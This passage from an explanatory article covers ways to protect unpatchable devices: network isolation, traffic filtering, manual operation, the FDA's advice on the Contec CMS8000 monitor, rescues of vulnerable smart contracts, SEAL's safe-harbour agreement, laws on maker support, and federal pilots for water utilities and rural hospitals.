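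All this takes time and money. While the plant is isolated, staff must do by hand some of the work that connected systems did automatically. CISA wants operators to be able to run this way for weeks or months, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CISA Urges Critical Infrastructure Providers to Make Plans to Remain Operational*. CISA has also asked equipment vendors to remove anything in their products that makes isolation harder, Cybersecurity Dive reports.

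Isolation also creates risks. Staff carry data in on removable drives that may be infected, outside monitoring becomes harder, and computers around the unpatchable device may miss patches they need.

Separation also tends to weaken over time. Lee describes how staff and contractors leave in place temporary connections they set up to transfer data or make a quick repair. People even find ways around data diodes, which physically limit data to one direction, when the rules become inconvenient. Over fifteen years, a single forgotten connection can expose a controller to every flaw published since its last patch. Owners therefore have to keep checking, and the Australian guidance recommends regular automatic tests of whether one network can reach the other.

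### Filtering traffic in front of the device

A firewall in front of a device can inspect incoming messages and block those that match a known attack. Security companies call this virtual patching, although the flaw stays in the device. One new rule can protect many owners quickly. CERT-EU says shared filtering services can update their rules in "hours rather than weeks", though its examples mainly concern internet-facing software, not controllers.

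Somebody has to understand the flaw well enough to write the firewall rule. Lee says only that filtered traffic is free from "known malicious content", which doesn't cover attacks nobody has described. A rule that is too narrow misses variations of the attack, and one that is too broad can block a legitimate command to a pump. The firewall also can't inspect encrypted messages unless the owner lets it decrypt them.

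A filter can instead allow only the few kinds of message that a device needs and block everything else. The owner needs to know the device's normal traffic, which an engineer can record over some weeks, but doesn't need to know the flaw. The filter may therefore stop attacks that nobody has discovered yet. It does not stop an attack that uses a permitted kind of message. Protocols such as Modbus don't check who is sending a command, so a harmful instruction can look just like an ordinary one.

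With either kind of filter, the owner has to buy the firewall, pay for a subscription to new rules, and adjust the firewall whenever the plant changes. If the subscription lapses, the firewall keeps blocking old attacks but gets no rules for new ones.

### Running the equipment by hand

Manual fallback means staff can open valves, start pumps and read gauges without the computer. It can keep the service running, although it does not keep an attacker out. CISA's *Primary Mitigations to Reduce Cyber Threats to Operational Technology* (2025) advises owners to practise manual operation and to test their backups and standby systems routinely.

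There is some evidence that manual operation can limit the damage from an attack. Corman says that most publicly known incidents that reached water utilities' control systems ended before they caused significant harm, or staff limited the damage by hand. In Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, for example, staff switched to manual operation after an attack in 2023. Attackers may not have been trying very hard in some of these cases, so the cases do not show how well manual operation would work against a determined attack. In the 2026 attacks on water utilities in 12 US states, operators temporarily could not monitor their systems, and some had to suspend water service briefly or deal with sewage floods, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

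Some newer equipment has no manual controls, and some does not work without an internet connection. The people who know how to run a plant by hand are also leaving. Corman cites a survey in which 57% of water operators expected to retire within ten years. A utility that buys automatic equipment to save on staff may no longer have enough people to run the plant without it.

Mechanical safeguards need fewer people. A pressure arrestor, for example, limits the pressure in a pipe whatever commands the controller sends to the pumps. It has no software to attack, so it can protect the pipe even from flaws that nobody has found. Corman's project, UnDisruptable27, helps water utilities choose and install such devices in a dozen towns that have hospitals. Most hospitals can operate for only two to four hours without water. In May the project was about halfway through, and one town had identified five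 possible safeguards. Corman did not report any tests of whether the safeguards would withstand an attack.

### A patient monitor that nobody could patch

Old medical devices still treat patients, so removing one can also harm them. On 30 January 2025 the FDA warned hospitals about the Contec CMS8000, a monitor that displays a patient's heartbeat, blood pressure and temperature. The CMS8000 had been on sale since about 2005, according to Englert.

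The FDA's *Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities with Certain Patient Monitors from Contec and Epsimed* (2025) describes three problems. An outsider could take control of the monitor, its software contained a hidden way in, and it sent patient data out of the hospital when connected to the internet. An attacker might also affect every such monitor on a network at once. The security company Claroty examined the device and thought careless design was more likely than a deliberate backdoor, though the danger to hospitals was much the same either way.

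No patch existed, so the FDA's advice depended on how the hospital used the monitor. If nurses relied on seeing the readings from another room, the hospital should unplug the monitor and stop using it. If someone watched the readings at the bedside, staff could keep using the monitor after unplugging the network cable and switching off any wireless connection. Staff should also check for readings that did not match the patient's condition. The FDA knew of no injuries or deaths from these flaws.

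A hypothetical ward has 20 such monitors, each in use 300 days a year, for a total of 6,000 patient-days. If the hospital disconnects them from the nurses' station but keeps using them, and nurses then notice a dangerous change too late once in every 3,000 patient-days, two patients a year would be harmed. If the monitors stay connected and there is a 1% chance each year of an attack that harms all 20 patients, an average of 0.2 patients a year would be harmed. Under these assumptions, disconnecting the monitors would do ten times as much harm. The two risks would be equal if the chance of an attack were 10% a year.

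The hospital can change these numbers by putting an extra nurse on the ward, or by moving the patients who most need remote monitoring to another model first. If replacements arrive in three months, disconnecting the monitors until then would harm half a patient on average instead of two. The example also leaves out the stolen data and the danger that an attacker could use a monitor to reach the rest of the hospital, both of which support the FDA's advice. The chance of an attack is the hardest number to estimate. AI may have raised it, but nobody has measured by how much.

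In July 2025 Contec released a patch that removed all of the monitor's networking functions. The FDA had already recommended isolating the monitor, and the patch made that isolation permanent. A hospital that needed remote monitoring still had to buy a different product.

The FDA's list of earlier notices shows that the agency judges each device separately. In 2019 it told patients with certain Medtronic heart implants to keep using them as intended, but advised users of some older Medtronic insulin pumps to replace them. In 2015 it encouraged hospitals to stop using the Symbiq infusion pump and switch to alternatives, according to Healthcare Packaging's *FDA warns medical device is vulnerable to cybersecurity threat*. Part of the difference is probably that a patient can replace an external pump much more easily than a heart implant.

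Replacement takes time even when everyone agrees to it. In 2021 Fresenius Kabi found that about 1,200 of its infusion pumps needed new hardware, and hospitals had to rely on temporary protections until it arrived. If the new model contains the same networking component, or its maker will stop supporting it in three years, the hospital may soon face the same problem again.

### Pausing a contract or moving its users

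No one can disconnect a smart contract from its network, but its developers can include a pause function that lets an administrator stop deposits, withdrawals or trading. Users lose access to their money during a pause, and they have to trust the administrator not to misuse the power. Pausing also works only if someone notices the attack quickly, since a thief can empty a contract in minutes.

Owners cannot always pause a contract that is under attack. When attackers struck Balancer in November 2025, its team paused the pools of money that it still could, but many older pools had been running for so long that their pause functions had expired. Balancer had built in the time limit so that users would not have to trust its administrators indefinitely.

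A pause is more useful when the contract's code can be replaced, because the team can repair the contract while it is stopped. But replaceable code also lets anyone who steals the administrator's keys replace the code with their own.

If a contract's code cannot be changed, users have to move their own money to a corrected contract, and many are slow to do so, as Zcash holders were after its upgrade. Moving a deposit may not be enough, because users often give a contract permission to spend tokens from their accounts. That permission lasts until they cancel it, even if they have stopped using the contract.

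The announcement is hard to word. If the developers say that the old contract is dangerous, thieves will look for the flaw while the money is still there. If they mention only new features, users have little reason to hurry.

### Rescue by friendly hackers

When users cannot move their money in time, someone else may use the flaw to take it before a thief does and return it later. The first large rescue took place in June 2016 at The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on Ethereum and had raised about $150 million. Programmers had been publicly discussing a type of mistake found in such contracts, and on 12 June one of The DAO's developers told investors that their money was not at risk. Five days later a thief began taking about 3.6 million ether, Ethereum's currency, nearly a third of the fund. It is not known whether the thief learned about the flaw from that discussion.

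A group of friendly hackers then used the same flaw to move most of the remaining money out of the thief's reach. The fund's rules stopped the thief from spending the stolen ether for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's community time to change the blockchain and reverse the theft.

In July 2017 a thief took about 153,000 ether from three wallets built on code from the company Parity. Parity publicly told users to move their money immediately. This warning also alerted other thieves that similar wallets were vulnerable, so the rescue had to be faster than the previous one. A volunteer group emptied the vulnerable wallets it could find, taking about 377,000 ether and other tokens, and returned the money to its owners in safer wallets.

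Parity issued corrected code the next day, but it contained another flaw. In November a user triggered it, apparently by accident, and destroyed a shared program that 587 wallets needed to work. About 514,000 ether has been stuck in them ever since. Rescuers could not move it to safety because no one could move it at all. Ethereum's community did not adopt a proposal to restore the program, although it had earlier changed the blockchain for The DAO.

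Rescuers also have to avoid revealing the flaw. On Ethereum, transactions normally wait in public view before they take effect, and automated programs copy any that look profitable and pay to go first. In September 2020 a group that included the security researcher known as samczsun found a flaw in a contract holding about $9.6 million. Without publishing a warning, they arranged for a mining company to process the rescue privately so that nobody could copy it.

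### Legal risk and the safe-harbour agreement

A rescuer takes other people's money without permission, which can look just like theft until the money comes back. In the United States, gaining access to a computer without authorisation can be a crime. Since 2022 the Department of Justice has told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, but that policy is not a defence in court. It describes testing and fixing flaws, and does not clearly cover taking millions of dollars from users. Users could also sue if a rescue went wrong.

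Samczsun later founded the Security Alliance, or SEAL. SEAL was the group arranging a rescue when an outsider moved the money from one of the contracts in Anthropic's study. In 2024 it published a safe-harbour agreement that a project can adopt before anything goes wrong. Under the agreement, the project promises not to take legal action against rescuers who follow its terms. The project also names the address where they must send the money, normally within 72 hours, and sets their reward, usually as a percentage with an upper limit.

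The agreement covers only attacks that are already under way, so it does not permit someone who uses AI to find a flaw to empty the contract as a precaution. This prevents people from presenting a theft as a rescue, but rescuers usually have to wait for an attack to start, and by then some money may already be gone. A private agreement also cannot bind prosecutors, and the project may have trouble enforcing it against users who never saw it.

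Balancer had adopted the agreement before it lost more than $120 million in a 2025 theft. According to a proposal its members discussed later that month, about $28 million had been recovered, including about $8 million by outside rescuers and an internal team. The agreement helped, but the recovered money fell far short of users' losses, and some rescuers might have acted without the agreement.

An abandoned contract may have nobody left to adopt such an agreement. A blockchain's users could agree on rules for these contracts in advance, including who may move the money and where it should go. Without such rules, someone who finds a flaw has to either take a legal risk by moving the money or leave it where a thief could take it.

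### What makers owe their customers

Owners pay for most protections themselves, but recent laws shift some of the cost to makers of new products. Section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which took effect on 29 March 2023, requires companies seeking FDA approval for a medical device that contains software and can connect to the internet to submit a plan for finding and handling flaws after sale. They also have to list the device's software components and make patches available on a regular schedule, or sooner for critical flaws that could cause uncontrolled risks.

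The law sets no minimum number of years for support. It generally covers older devices only if their makers apply for a new approval, for example after a significant change, so it does little to help a hospital that keeps a scanner from 2015.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act requires makers of most products sold from 11 December 2027 to handle flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. They must also tell buyers the month and year in which support will end. Makers must take the expected period of use into account when setting that date, so industrial controllers, which usually last 10 to 15 years, should get more than five years of support, though regulators will have to decide how much more.

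Neither law guarantees repairs after a maker closes. The preamble to the European law suggests that makers consider releasing their source code when support ends, so that others can take over, but does not require it. Buyers can ask for stronger contract terms, such as having a third party hold a copy of the code and release it if the maker closes. A large hospital group is more likely to get this than a single clinic.

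### Free help for water utilities

For equipment already in use, small owners depend more on public programmes. About 90% of US water utilities serve fewer than 3,300 people and have little money or expertise for security, according to FDD's *7 Ways the U.S. Is Trying To Defend Its Water System* (2026). Many are also hard to warn. Corman says that only about 420 of the country's 53,000 community water systems belong to WaterISAC, the sector's information-sharing network.

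On 31 August 2026 the White House launched Project Watershed 250, a six-month pilot that offers Texas water utilities free help from cybersecurity and AI companies, including Microsoft, Google and Cloudflare, according to Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026). The companies assess a utility's systems, test its defences and help its staff fix the problems found. This could do more for an unpatchable controller than another warning, because somebody has to rearrange the network around it.

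Texas has more than 7,400 public water systems, according to Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot*, but the announcement gives no figure for how many the pilot will reach. National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross wants to "scale proven solutions across the country", CyberScoop reports. By early December, the organisers had published no results showing which solutions work.

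The Cyber Readiness Institute ran an earlier pilot with water utilities, described in *Water Utilities Need Cyber Support*. It later concluded, in a passage that Corman quotes, that "free cybersecurity resources alone rarely translate into operational improvements". Corman would therefore bring a town's hospital and emergency managers into the discussion, since a utility that would not spend money after a general warning may do so for a customer that cannot operate without water.

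### Free help for rural hospitals

In June 2026 a presidential order directed the Department of Homeland Security to make AI security tools easier for rural hospitals, local utilities and others to get, according to Rural Health Information Hub's *EOP* (2026). On 26 October the White House followed with Project Lifeline 250, a six-month pilot for rural hospitals in South Carolina. *National cyber director rolls out latest pilot in South Carolina* (Starks, 2026) reports that companies including Cisco and Microsoft will provide free services.

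Lifeline 250 deals directly with equipment that hospitals can't patch. Besides defending networks, it is meant to identify and replace high-risk and old devices, and to supply physical backups after an attack so that a hospital can continue critical care. These backups are particularly useful in rural areas, where patients have to travel farther if a hospital turns ambulances away.

The organisers of a federal cybersecurity pilot chose a hospital in Newberry to receive free services (Greenville Business Magazine, *Newberry Hospital Chosen for Free Federal Cybersecurity Pilot Program*, 2026). They also plan to evaluate which tools would suit nationwide use (Muoio, *South Carolina's rural hospitals receive free cyber support under pilot program*, 2026). In early December the pilot was less than six weeks old, and the organisers had published no figures on devices replaced or attacks prevented.

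The only measured results from similar programmes are participation figures. In June 2024 Microsoft and Google offered rural hospitals free or discounted security products and advice. Nextgov's *Under a quarter of rural hospitals are using White House’s free cyber* (2024) reports that under a quarter of rural hospitals were using the help by that September. Healthcare Facilities Today's *More Than 700 Rural Hospitals Join Microsoft Cybersecurity Initiative* reports that more than 700 hospitals had joined Microsoft's programme about 18 months after it began. Participation grew, but a hospital can join, receive an assessment, and still leave its old monitors connected as before.

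A better measure would be how many vulnerable devices each hospital had isolated or replaced, and how many were still isolated a year later. The second figure matters because Lifeline 250 is due to end in late April 2027, and the White House has not said what will happen afterwards. A new patient monitor will keep working when the free services stop, but someone will have to pay for updates to a firewall that protects an old one.
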